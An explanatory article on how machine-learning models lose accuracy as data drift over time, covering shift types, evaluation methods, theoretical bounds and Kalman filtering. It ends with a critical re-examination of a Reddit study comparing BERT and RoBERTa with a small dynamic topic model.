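# How Well Large Pretrained Models Predict as Data Change Over Time, Compared with Small Dynamic Models

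## Data that change over time, and the models compared

A machine-learning model learns from data collected up to some date, and its users then apply it to later data. Suppose someone trains a model on a share-trading forum's posts from 2020 to predict from a new post's text how many comments it will get, then keeps using the model through 2021 without updating its parameters. In January 2021 the share price of GameStop, an American video game retailer, rose sharply, and posts about the company took over much of the forum. Whether the model still predicts well depends on what exactly changed between the two years. *The future is different* (Cvejoski, Sánchez and Ojeda, 2022) uses Reddit posts to compare large language models on this task with a small model that follows a forum's topics through time. The general question is how much accuracy large pretrained models lose as their training data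 age, and whether small models that track the change lose less.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the input (the text of the post), Y for the correct answer (the number of comments) and P(X,Y) for their joint distribution, which gives how often each combination occurs. Temporal shift is a change over time in that distribution. It factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

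*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, classifies data shifts by which factor changes. The forum examples below use invented numbers and, for simplicity, only two values of Y, "busy" and "quiet".

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose 20% of posts mention GameStop, and 70% of those become busy, compared with 10% of other posts. The best rule predicts "busy" for GameStop posts and "quiet" for all others, and it is wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14% of posts. Next year, 60% of posts mention GameStop and the two rates stay the same. The rule is still the best one, but it is now wrong on 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22% of posts, because GameStop posts, which are harder to predict, have become more common.

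Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier is still running and flags 5% of patients. Suppose 5% is also the true January rate, and that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of other patients. At the August rate, a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or about 0.8%. At the January rate, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. So P(Y|X) has changed too, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. Label shift often changes P(Y|X) in this way, so the categories of shift overlap.

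Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input comes to have a different correct answer. If GameStop posts stay at 20% in both years but users lose interest in the subject, so that 15% of those posts become busy instead of 70%, the old rule still predicts "busy" for them and is wrong on 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 25% of all posts. A rule trained on the second year's posts would predict "quiet" everywhere and be wrong on 11%. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of timestamped datasets, give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which used to mark a paper as computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. A classifier that predicts a paper's field from its title has to be updated to reflect this change.

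Terminology varies between papers. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(X) and calls it "pure" when P(Y|X) stays fixed. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) that affects a model's predictions, a definition that would cover every example above.

### What shows without labels

A label is the correct answer attached to an example. Forum posts collect most of their comments quickly, but other labels can take much longer or never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) mentions that fraudulent chargebacks take weeks to confirm and that lenders learn the outcome only for applicants they accepted.

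A monitor that receives only text can detect covariate shift, such as a rise in the share of GameStop posts from 20% to 60%, but not concept drift with a fixed P(X). In the example above, that share is 20% in both years, so there is no change in the text to detect. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that if the inputs have the same distribution in both periods, a method that estimates performance from inputs alone should report no change, even though the true change can be arbitrarily large. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, proves that when only P(Y|X) changes, no summary of error estimates computed from the inputs detects the change better than chance.

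*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested drift detection on synthetic data streams. A detector that used only the inputs detected a covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every pure concept change. Oda's monitor, which also uses labels, needed 1,300 examples to detect concept drift. When the labels were delayed by 1,000 and 2,000 examples, detection was delayed by the same amount, to 2,300 and 3,300 examples. An input-only detector can also detect cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes, but the inputs alone don't show that P(Y|X) has changed.

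Label shift can be detected without new labels if P(X|Y) has stayed fixed. Lipton and colleagues do this using a classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the sick and 2% of the healthy in data from the training period. If it flags 6.4% of January's patients, the true disease rate q must satisfy 0.9q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.064, which gives q = 5% without any diagnoses from January.

The same classifier shows that a score can change even when the classifier does not. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who are really ill, is about 4% when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and about 70% when 5% do. Accuracy also changes with prevalence, though less in this case. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall (the share of sick patients flagged, here 90%) and specificity (the share of healthy patients left unflagged, here 98%), which do not change with prevalence under label shift.

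### Splits, scores and decay

The standard way to test a model is to split the examples at random, train on most of them and test on the rest. If all the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data from that distribution. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes how this practice shaped MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In an earlier competition, the training digits came from census workers and the official test digits from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. Yann LeCun then put writers from both groups in both the training and test sets, so that the two sets were alike.

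A random split of two years of forum posts mixes earlier and later posts in both the training and test sets. Posts from 2021 end up in the training set, so a model can be trained on the GameStop episode and then tested on it. A time split trains on data from before a date and tests on data from after it. Yao and colleagues train on American yearbook portraits from before 1970 and test on later ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) requires studies to use a time split, because only a time split tests a model on data from after its training period, as deployment does. It adds that no split can reveal drift in a dataset collected at a single moment. Even with a time split, the text used to pretrain a model can contain information from the test period, a problem called look-ahead leakage.

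Measuring how much performance drops over time requires both a split by time and a random split. Cvejoski and colleagues set aside the last stretch of each forum's history, then randomly divided the earlier posts into 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The in-distribution score is performance on the test posts, which come from the same period as the training posts. The future score is performance on the later posts. Decay is the difference between the two scores, signed so that a positive number always means worse performance on the later posts.

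Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compute a model's future score and decay from a grid with one row per training cutoff (the date of the latest training data) and one column per test period. If a model trained through 2020 scores 90% on held-out posts from 2020, 86% on posts from 2021 and 82% on posts from 2022, its future score is 84%, the average for the two later years, and its decay is 6 points, the drop from its in-distribution score of 90%. Yao and colleagues average the in-distribution score over the whole training period instead of using only the most recent period, so decay figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

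Iovine and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy may fall because later data are harder to predict, not because the model is out of date. They propose dividing the old model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. In the forum example with covariate shift, accuracy fell from 86% to 78%, but a newly trained model would also get 78%, so the ratio is 1 and retraining would gain nothing. In the example with concept drift, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, while a new model would get 89%, so the ratio is 0.84.

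### R-squared and perplexity

For predicting the number of comments itself, a common measure is R-squared. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction, the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Despite its name, R-squared can be negative, which means that predicting the average would have done better. On new data it has no lower limit. The documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example with true values 1, 2, 3 and predictions 3, 2, 1. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

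R-squared depends on which average the model is compared with. Suppose a model is trained in a year when posts averaged 50 comments, and it predicts 40, 50 and 60 comments for three future posts that get 10, 20 and 30. It ranks the posts perfectly, but each prediction is 30 too high. Its squared errors add up to 2,700, against 200 for a constant guess of 20, the future posts' own average, so R-squared is −12.5. But nobody could have known that average in advance. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) uses the average of the training data instead. A constant guess of 50 has squared errors totalling 2,900, so the same model scores about 0.07. A large negative R-squared on future data can therefore come from a change in the general level, even if the model still ranks the posts correctly.

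Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* (2013) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. If the last word is instead a name that became common only after training, with probability 1/2,048, perplexity rises to 16. In a thousand-word text with a perplexity of 4, however, the same change to one word would raise perplexity only to about 4.02. The machine-learning writer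 Sebastian Raschka warns that a few subjects or kinds of word can have very high losses while the overall figure looks reasonable. Temporal shift is likely to increase losses on new names and events, and an average over the whole text can hide that increase.

### The models

A large pretrained model learns from a broad corpus and is then reused for a particular task. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), for example, are language models that learned by filling in missing words in large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task and adjusts the model's weights. With a frozen encoder, those weights stay fixed and only a small output layer is trained. With prompting, the user describes the task in the input, and can include recent material, without further training.

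Small static models learn the task from scratch and do not change after training. Cvejoski and colleagues include one whose only input is the word counts of a post. Holzinger and Colletti train small image networks on the yearbook portraits.

A dynamic model represents how the data evolve. The simplest kind stores a single number and updates it. Suppose a model predicts the average number of comments on a forum's posts, starting at 50, and each week replaces its estimate with 80% of the old value plus 20% of the new week's average. If posts now average 20 comments, the estimate falls to 44, then 39.2, and reaches about 23 after ten weeks, while a static model that predicted 50 at the start still predicts 50. Recurrent networks and state-space models work in the same way, but they store a list of numbers and usually learn the rule for updating it. A model can also count as dynamic because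 someone refits it on a schedule, as Yao and colleagues do in their streaming evaluation, where they update a model at each time step and test it on the next few.

The networks in Holzinger and Colletti's study are recurrent only over the words within a single product review. They carry nothing over from one year's reviews to the next, so they are static models over calendar time.

Size, pretraining and dynamics are separate properties, and most combinations are possible.

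| Model | Size | Pretrained | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned once on old posts | large | yes | no |
| BERT, fine-tuned again every month | large | yes | yes |
| Small image network trained on old portraits | small | no | no |
| Topic model with a state that moves each week | small | no | yes |

The model in the first row differs from the one in the last in all three properties, so when it loses, the result alone does not show which property was responsible. The properties are hard to separate in Holzinger and Colletti's study because the small text networks all take their input from a frozen RoBERTa, so none is free of pretraining, and the model families also differ in capacity.

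The meaning of "large" has also changed. BERT's two standard sizes have about 110 million and 340 million parameters, and in 2022 it counted as a large model. In 2026 Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora, just to measure how text ages, and used a 4-billion-parameter model to turn documents into vectors. BERT is small by current standards, so results about it apply to today's large models only to the extent that decay doesn't depend much on size.

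## What theory predicts about old data and model size

Learning theory connects model size to temporal shift because a more complex model needs more training examples. A forum produces only so many posts a day, so getting more examples means using older posts.

### How far back to train

Suppose someone trains a model on the n most recent examples and uses it on today's data. The model will do worse than the best rule of its kind, for two reasons. First, n examples are a finite sample, so the model partly fits noise. This statistical error is roughly c√(d/n), where c is a constant and d is the effective complexity, a measure of how much the model has to learn from the examples. Second, the examples are old. Let D be the drift per example, the most by which the error rate of any fixed rule can change between one example and the next. The average age of the n examples is about n/2, so the drift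 error is at most about Dn/2. The total is

$$\text{excess error} \approx c\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \frac{Dn}{2}$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, and substituting it back gives the error:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{c\sqrt{d}}{D}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{excess error} \approx 1.5\,(c^2 d D)^{1/3}$$

With c = 1, two complexities and two rates of drift give these values:

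| Effective complexity d | Drift per example D | Best window n* | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 46,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 215,000 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.000000001 | 4.6 million | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000001 | 21.5 million | 0.032 |

Excess error is measured from the best rule each model can express, and a complex model can usually express a better one. Fast drift favours small models. At the faster drift, the complex model's best rule has to be about 25 percentage points more accurate than the simple model's to make up for its larger excess error, while at the slower drift 2.5 points are enough.

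Pretraining can reverse this conclusion. A pretrained model has already learned much of what it needs from another corpus, so it may have little left to learn from the recent data. If it only has to learn an output layer with an effective complexity of 100, its excess error is 0.07, the same as the small model's, and its best rule may be much better. But if the shift makes the pretrained features less informative, the best rule that an output layer can build on them gets worse, and choosing a different window can't fix that.

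The same sketch applies to a static model that stays in use. After k further examples, the drift error can grow by another Dk, which at the faster drift is up to 0.1 after 100,000 examples. This extra term does not depend on d, so the sketch predicts that a complex model starts out worse when data are changing, but it gives no reason to expect faster decay afterwards.

### Bounds for a drifting target

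Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, proved bounds for a simple form of concept drift. The inputs always come from the same distribution, and the labels contain no noise. An adversary chooses a sequence of target functions before the learner sees any examples, and each function may differ from the previous one on at most a fraction D of inputs. They measure the complexity of a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3.

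Helmbold and Long's algorithm uses only the latest examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It keeps the probability of a mistake below ε if the drift is at most about ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Helmbold and Long also prove that, for two common classes of rule, flat boundaries and boxes, no algorithm can do this if the drift is above a constant times ε²/d. Without any limit on the drift, the adversary could choose at random between "always yes" and "always no" at every step, and no algorithm would be right more than half the time.

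Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, studied learning when the distribution of examples changes, including the case where inputs and labels come from a changing joint distribution, which allows for noisy labels. For that case, Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that an algorithm can come within ε of the best rule in the class if the drift is at most about ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that the drift must be at most of order ε³/d for any algorithm to do so. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, noise reduces the tolerable drift from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Solving D = ε³/d for ε gives (dD)^(1/3), which is the formula from the sketch without its constants.

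These formulas require a known limit on the drift to choose the window, and in practice nobody knows one. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) gave an algorithm that adapts to a varying rate of drift in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, but it works only if some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) removed that requirement in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. They assume that the examples are independent, though each may come from a different distribution, and that the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

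Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and keeps doubling it. Before each doubling, it finds the largest difference, across all rules in the class, between a rule's error rate on the current window and on the doubled one. If chance could explain the difference, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise, it stops. With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If there is no drift, the algorithm does almost as well as one designed for data without drift. However, comparing the windows can take a lot of computation, and Mazzetto and Upfal work out how to do it only for binary classification and linear regression.

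They also show that old data can remain useful even when the distribution drifts at every step. In one of their examples, the labels of two small groups of inputs are reversed alternately, one group at a time. The distribution changes by D at every step but is never further than D from today's, so the whole history remains useful. The sketch above assumes that drift accumulates, so it is too pessimistic about changes that go back and forth, as seasonal ones partly do.

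### Regret under a variation budget

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) adds up the losses over T decisions, whereas the bounds so far concern a single prediction at the end of a history. At each step, a learner chooses an action, such as a setting of a model's parameters, and incurs a loss. It then receives a noisy measurement of either the loss or its gradient, the slope of the loss at that action. Dynamic regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total for an oracle that takes the best action at every step.

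The cost functions may change in any pattern, as long as the total change stays within a variation budget V. The change at each step is measured as the largest change in cost at any action, so the budget allows a few large jumps or many small changes. Besbes and colleagues also assume that the costs are convex (bowl-shaped), that the costs and their gradients are bounded, and that the best action is never at the edge of the allowed range.

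One of their examples shows how much worse a fixed action can do than one that changes. The loss from action x is x² in the first half of the period and x² − 2x in the second. The best fixed action is 0.5, and its loss is 0.25 higher per step than the loss from playing 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, however long the period lasts.

For convex costs and noisy gradients, the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee is of order

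$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

A learner can achieve this rate by restarting an ordinary optimisation algorithm every (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which discards what it learned from older data. With a million steps and V = 1, ignoring constants, it restarts every 10,000 steps and its regret averages 0.01 per step. With V = 1,000, it restarts every 100 steps and its regret averages 0.1 per step. Gradient descent without restarts achieves the same rate with a suitable constant step size. Regret per step grows with the cube root of V/T, the average drift, as in the sketch. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can bring average regret to zero.

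Besbes and colleagues' learner must be given V in advance, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) reaches the same rate in V and T without it. Such bounds also depend on the model's complexity. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) studies a learner that sees only the reward of the action it chose, where the reward depends linearly on d features. Its regret is at least of order d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3), so going from 100 features to 10,000 raises this lower bound by a factor of about 22.

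### Tracking a state with a Kalman filter

A variation budget limits how much the world changes but does not specify how. State-space models assume a particular form of change, and if the assumption is roughly right they can use old data without treating them as current. The simplest example is a one-dimensional Kalman filter. Suppose that the true average number of comments on a forum's posts moves each week by a random amount with variance q, and that each week's measured average differs from the true one by noise with variance r. The filter stores an estimate m and its variance P. When a new measurement y arrives, it computes

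$$P^- = P + q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}$$

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y - m), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - K)P^-$$

The first formula increases the uncertainty because the true average may have moved since last week. The gain K is the weight the filter puts on the new measurement.

If the estimate is 50 with variance 7.2, and q = 1.8 and r = 36, adding q raises the variance to 9, so the gain is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2. If this week's posts average 20 comments, the new estimate is 50 + 0.2 × (20 − 50) = 44. The new variance is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, the same as before, so the gain will be 0.2 again next week. With these settings, the filter matches the earlier rule, which combined 80% of the old value with 20% of the new week's average.

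Faster drift raises the gain. This table keeps r at 36 and shows where the gain settles:

| Weekly drift variance q | Gain K | New estimate after 50, then a week at 20 | Equivalent number of weeks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.07 | 48 | 28 |
| 1.8 | 0.20 | 44 | 9 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 35 | 3 |

The last column gives the number of equally weighted weeks whose average would contain as much measurement noise as the filter's estimate. This number shrinks as drift increases, as the best window does in the sketch. With no drift, the gain would keep falling towards zero, and the filter would end up averaging the whole history.

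A filter can also track the output layer of a large network. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (2023) combines a Kalman filter with features from a deep network. On CLOC, a benchmark of photographs in time order, this method did considerably better than the alternatives when the network was pretrained, but only matched ordinary online training with replay of old examples when the network started from scratch. Tracking and pretraining can therefore work together, and a small model such as the neural dynamic topic model that Cvejoski and colleagues tested on Reddit is only one way to update a state over time.

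### The falling value of old data

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measure an old dataset by its equivalent size, which is the amount of current data that would train a model to the same loss on current data. They prove that if the distribution has changed, even an infinite amount of old data has a finite equivalent size, because the model converges on the old distribution instead of the present one.

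Suppose 70% of GameStop posts used to become busy and 65% do now. Unlimited old posts would give an estimate of 70% for the current share, with a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. An estimate from n recent posts has an expected squared error of 0.65 × 0.35/n, which equals 0.0025 at n = 91. So for estimating the current share, any number of old posts is worth at most 91 recent ones.

Adding old data can also increase error. With 400 recent posts, the expected squared error is about 0.0006. Pooling them with 10,000 old posts raises it to about 0.0023, because the old posts dominate the average. Valavi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that deletes the oldest data as long as the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in quantity. They note that giving old data less weight would be better in principle, but the right weights change with the size of the dataset, and recalculating them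 each time takes a lot of computation.

They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the age of the data matters more in larger datasets. A model trained on very little data predicts badly even if the data are recent, but as the dataset grows, the age of the data becomes the main limit on the model's accuracy. A firm that collects more data per month should therefore retrain more often.

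To measure the effect, they used Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018, divided mostly into single months. For each period, they trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, with 44.9 million parameters on between 1.25 million and 40 million words. They tested each model on text from all the other periods, then used the test period's learning curve to estimate how much text from that period would give the same loss. After roughly seven years, 100 MB of text trained a model about as well as 50 MB of current text. The rate of decline was similar across training years.

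The seven-year figure is approximate. The learning curve is flat at low losses, so near a loss of 4 a change of 0.1 moves the estimated equivalent size by about 50 MB, and some datasets were estimated to be worth more than 100%. The figure also comes from a single website, one small architecture and one amount of text. By Valavi and colleagues' theorem, a larger corpus would lose a greater share of its value over the same period. The experiment did not vary model size, so it does not show whether larger models lose more from old data. It also did not test pretraining, since every model was trained from scratch.

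### From bounds to real models

The d in these formulas is an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, calculate it for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Each independent input with variance s contributes s²/(s + λ)². Suppose a model has 10,000 such inputs, of which 100 have a variance of 9 and the rest 0.01, and let λ = 1. The first 100 contribute 0.81 each and the others about 0.0001 each, so the effective dimension is about 82. The same calculation applies to a frozen encoder of any size with a ridge output layer. When the whole network is trained, Song and Ding can only bound the difference between its risk and that of a ridge model used to approximate it.

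Their theory also explains why the ranking of two models can depend on the training window. Suppose a complex model fits the true relationship more closely than a simple one, which lowers its squared error by a fixed 0.05. Suppose also that variance and drift add 2/h + h²/1,000,000 more error to the complex model than to the simple one, for a window of h examples. The complex model then has lower total error if the window is between about 41 and 200 examples, and higher error outside that range. If its fixed advantage were less than 0.03, it would have higher error at every window length. A test with only one window length would not show that the ranking can change.

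Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, found that the best window also varies from one crisis to the next. They predicted returns for 17 groups of American shares from 1990 to 2016 with a procedure that chose the model and the window together. Its average R-squared, measured against a constant prediction of zero, was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession, the procedure scored 0.027 and the shortest fixed window 0.009, while the medium and long windows had negative scores. But discarding old data was not always a large improvement, even in a recession. The best long window scored 0.117 in 2001, compared with the procedure's 0.125, and 0.039 in 2008, compared with 0.041.

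Worst-case bounds are too loose to predict such rankings. Mazzetto and Upfal's proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. With d = 100, 46,000 examples and c = 1, the statistical error is about 0.047, so the guarantee allows an error of about 0.98 before counting any drift. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this barely constrains how a particular classifier will perform. The bounds do indicate how error grows with drift and complexity, but the constants that determine which of two real models predicts better have to come from experiments.

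Sudden breaks are also a problem for dynamic models. In the Kalman example, a fall from 50 comments to 20 is about 4.5 standard deviations, which should almost never happen under the filter's assumptions. Yet the estimate only moves to 44, because the gain depends on the assumed variances and not on the size of the prediction error. A model that extrapolated a trend would continue the one from before the break. Some changes also can't be seen in earlier data. Valavi and colleagues mention "covfefe", a word that no dataset contained before Donald Trump tweeted it.

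If a break makes all the old data useless, the model has to learn from the data that come after it. With c = 1, reducing the statistical error to 0.1 takes 10,000 new examples if the effective complexity is 100, and a million if it is 10,000.

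## BERT and RoBERTa against a small dynamic topic model on Reddit

Cvejoski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on old posts from four Reddit forums, trained their small topic model on the same posts, and compared how well all three predicted the number of comments on later posts. They concluded that the large models fail at the task and that the small model's performance drops much less. The results in their tables are more mixed, and some of the worst scores look more like the result of failed training runs than of performance declining over time.

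### Four forums and a held-out future

AskScience is for questions about science, Politics covers American politics, and WallStreetBets is about share trading. The Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump until Reddit banned it in June 2020. Cvejoski and colleagues removed automated posts and posts of fewer than 20 words, then sampled up to 500 posts a week, or 1,000 a month for AskScience. They held out the last 20 weeks, or 20 months for AskScience, as future data.

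| Forum | Training period | Future period | Training posts | Future posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskScience | Jan 2018 – Dec 2019 | Jan 2020 – Sep 2021 | 11,259 | 12,217 |
| Politics | Jan 2019 – May 2021 | May – Sep 2021 | 25,432 | 3,214 |
| The Donald | Jan 2018 – Oct 2019 | Oct 2019 – Feb 2020 | 37,140 | 10,000 |
| WallStreetBets | Jan 2020 – May 2021 | May – Sep 2021 | 28,297 | 9,882 |

The preprint's table lists 25 future weeks for The Donald and WallStreetBets, but the dates and the number of posts fit about 20. The GameStop episode of January 2021 falls within the WallStreetBets training period, so every model could learn from posts about it, and the test covers the months afterwards.

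### How the dynamic model works

The small model has about 7% as many parameters as the large ones, or roughly 8 million. Its first part is a dynamic topic model, which describes each post as a mixture of 25, 50 or 100 topics and lets the usual mixture change from week to week. (For AskScience the time step is a month.) Three formulas define it:

$$\eta_t = \mu(\eta_{t-1}) + \text{noise}$$

$$\zeta = W\eta_t + c + \text{noise}, \qquad \theta = \text{softmax}(f(\zeta))$$

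The forum's state in week t is η, a list with one number per topic. A small neural network, μ, computes the next week's expected state from this week's. This is the same idea as the Kalman filter's moving average, except that the model learns how the state moves instead of assuming a random walk. Each post has its own list of numbers, ζ, which scatters around a value set by the forum's state. Another network, f, and the softmax function convert ζ into the post's topic proportions, θ. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

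Each topic is a probability distribution over about 5,000 words that stays fixed, so the model can represent a growing share of posts about GameStop, but not a new word or a change in the words people use for an old subject. During training, one network estimates the weekly states from the word counts of all the training weeks, and another estimates each post's ζ from its own words. The training objective rewards assigning high probability to the posts' words and penalises estimated states that differ from what μ predicts.

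The second part processes the post itself. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that takes in one word at a time, produces a vector u for each word. The model then combines these vectors into one summary of the post:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j \theta_i\, a_{ij}\, u_j$$

Here a is an attention weight, which is high when word j matches topic i. (The full formula also subtracts a constant from each topic's proportion.) Suppose there are two topics, GameStop and everything else. The word "gme", GameStop's ticker symbol, has an attention weight of 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If the post's topic proportions are 70% GameStop and 30% everything else, the total weight on "gme" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If they are 20% and 80%, the total is 0.24. A final small network predicts the number of comments from the summary.

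To predict for a later week, Cvejoski and colleagues start from the last state of the training period and apply μ once for each week after it, adding noise each time. They repeat this with different random draws and average the predictions. No data from the later weeks updates the state, so the model extrapolates from its training cutoff for up to 20 steps. This makes the comparison fairer than many others, because the small model gets no newer data than BERT does.

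The preprint's prediction formula draws ζ for a future post from the forecast state alone, without using the post's words. Under this formula, one baseline, which predicts only from ζ, would predict the same number of comments for every post in a week. Yet it reached an R-squared of 0.510 on WallStreetBets, so the code probably does something different from the formula.

Cvejoski and colleagues also present the topics as a way to interpret events. Their GameStop topic became more common before the company's share price peaked on 28 January 2021. But the network estimated the weekly states using word counts up to May, so the topic's early rise is a retrospective estimate, not a forecast.

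### The scores

The baselines include a network that uses only word counts, BERT and RoBERTa on their own, and versions with static topics, whose topic model has no state that changes over time. The table shows R-squared on held-out posts from the training period, then on future posts. For models with topics, it gives results for the number of topics that scored best on the training period, since someone choosing a model in advance would not know the future scores.

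| Model | AskScience | Politics | The Donald | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.001 → 0.011 ± 0.012 | 0.628 → −2.507 ± 8.977 | 0.416 → −0.009 ± 0.010 | 0.586 → 0.481 ± 0.506 |
| BERT | 0.071 → −1.029 ± 0.756 | 0.682 → −4.569 ± 14.48 | 0.667 → −0.047 ± 0.029 | 0.685 → −2.044 ± 8.304 |
| RoBERTa | 0.048 → 0.105 ± 0.158 | 0.731 → 0.087 ± 0.352 | 0.529 → 0.110 ± 0.258 | 0.548 → −0.002 ± 0.009 |
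| BERT, static topics | 0.097 → 0.134 ± 0.171 | 0.727 → −0.031 ± 0.077 | 0.666 → −0.116 ± 0.072 | 0.829 → 0.042 ± 0.054 |
| GRU, static topics | 0.056 → 0.150 ± 0.118 | 0.706 → 0.194 ± 0.255 | 0.377 → 0.084 ± 0.250 | 0.513 → −0.017 ± 0.015 |
| GRU, dynamic topics | 0.040 → 0.173 ± 0.161 | 0.689 → 0.408 ± 0.221 | 0.437 → 0.045 ± 0.181 | 0.534 → 0.503 ± 0.291 |

In the training period, the better of BERT and RoBERTa beat the dynamic model on every forum, by 6% on Politics and 53% on The Donald. On future posts, the dynamic model did much better than either of them on Politics and WallStreetBets. On AskScience, no model could predict much even in the training period, so there was little accuracy to lose, and most scores rose afterwards. On The Donald, every model lost most of its accuracy, and RoBERTa scored slightly higher than the others.

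The results depend on the number of topics. On WallStreetBets, the dynamic model's best future score was 0.524, with 100 topics. BERT with 50 static topics scored 0.494 ± 0.120, but nobody would have chosen that version in advance, because its training-period score was only 0.406, against 0.829 for the version with 100 topics. The dynamic model failed with 25 topics on both Politics and WallStreetBets, scoring −0.016 on each. The network with word counts has no topics to choose, and its score of 0.481 on WallStreetBets weakens the claim that the forum's changes call for a dynamic model.

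### Where the headline percentages come from

According to the preprint's abstract, the large models' scores fall by about 88% on average "in the best case!" and the small model's by between 2% and 40%. The 88% is RoBERTa's fall on Politics, from 0.731 to 0.087. RoBERTa's score fell less on The Donald, by 79%, but the abstract's claim covers only forums whose topics change over time, and Cvejoski and colleagues do not count The Donald as one.

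In 2024, Cvejoski and colleagues published a revised version at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, under a title that no longer mentions large models failing. Its abstract no longer restricts the result to changing forums and gives the large models' smallest loss as 79%. That matches RoBERTa's loss on The Donald in the preprint, so the figure probably changed because the result now includes The Donald, not because the large models did better.

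The small model's 40% loss is its drop on Politics, from 0.689 to 0.408. The 2% loss appears to be a mistake, because it fits only a comparison of the WallStreetBets training-period score with 50 topics (0.534) to the future score with 100 topics (0.524). With 50 topics in both periods, the loss is 6%. With 100 topics in both, the score rises slightly, from 0.507 to 0.524, and with 25 it falls from 0.499 to −0.016.

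The published abstract replaces the 2% with 33%. No pair of the dynamic model's scores in the preprint gives that number, so it must come from new or recalculated results. A best-case loss of 33% makes for a much weaker claim than one of 2%, though it is still smaller than 79%.

### What the error bars measure

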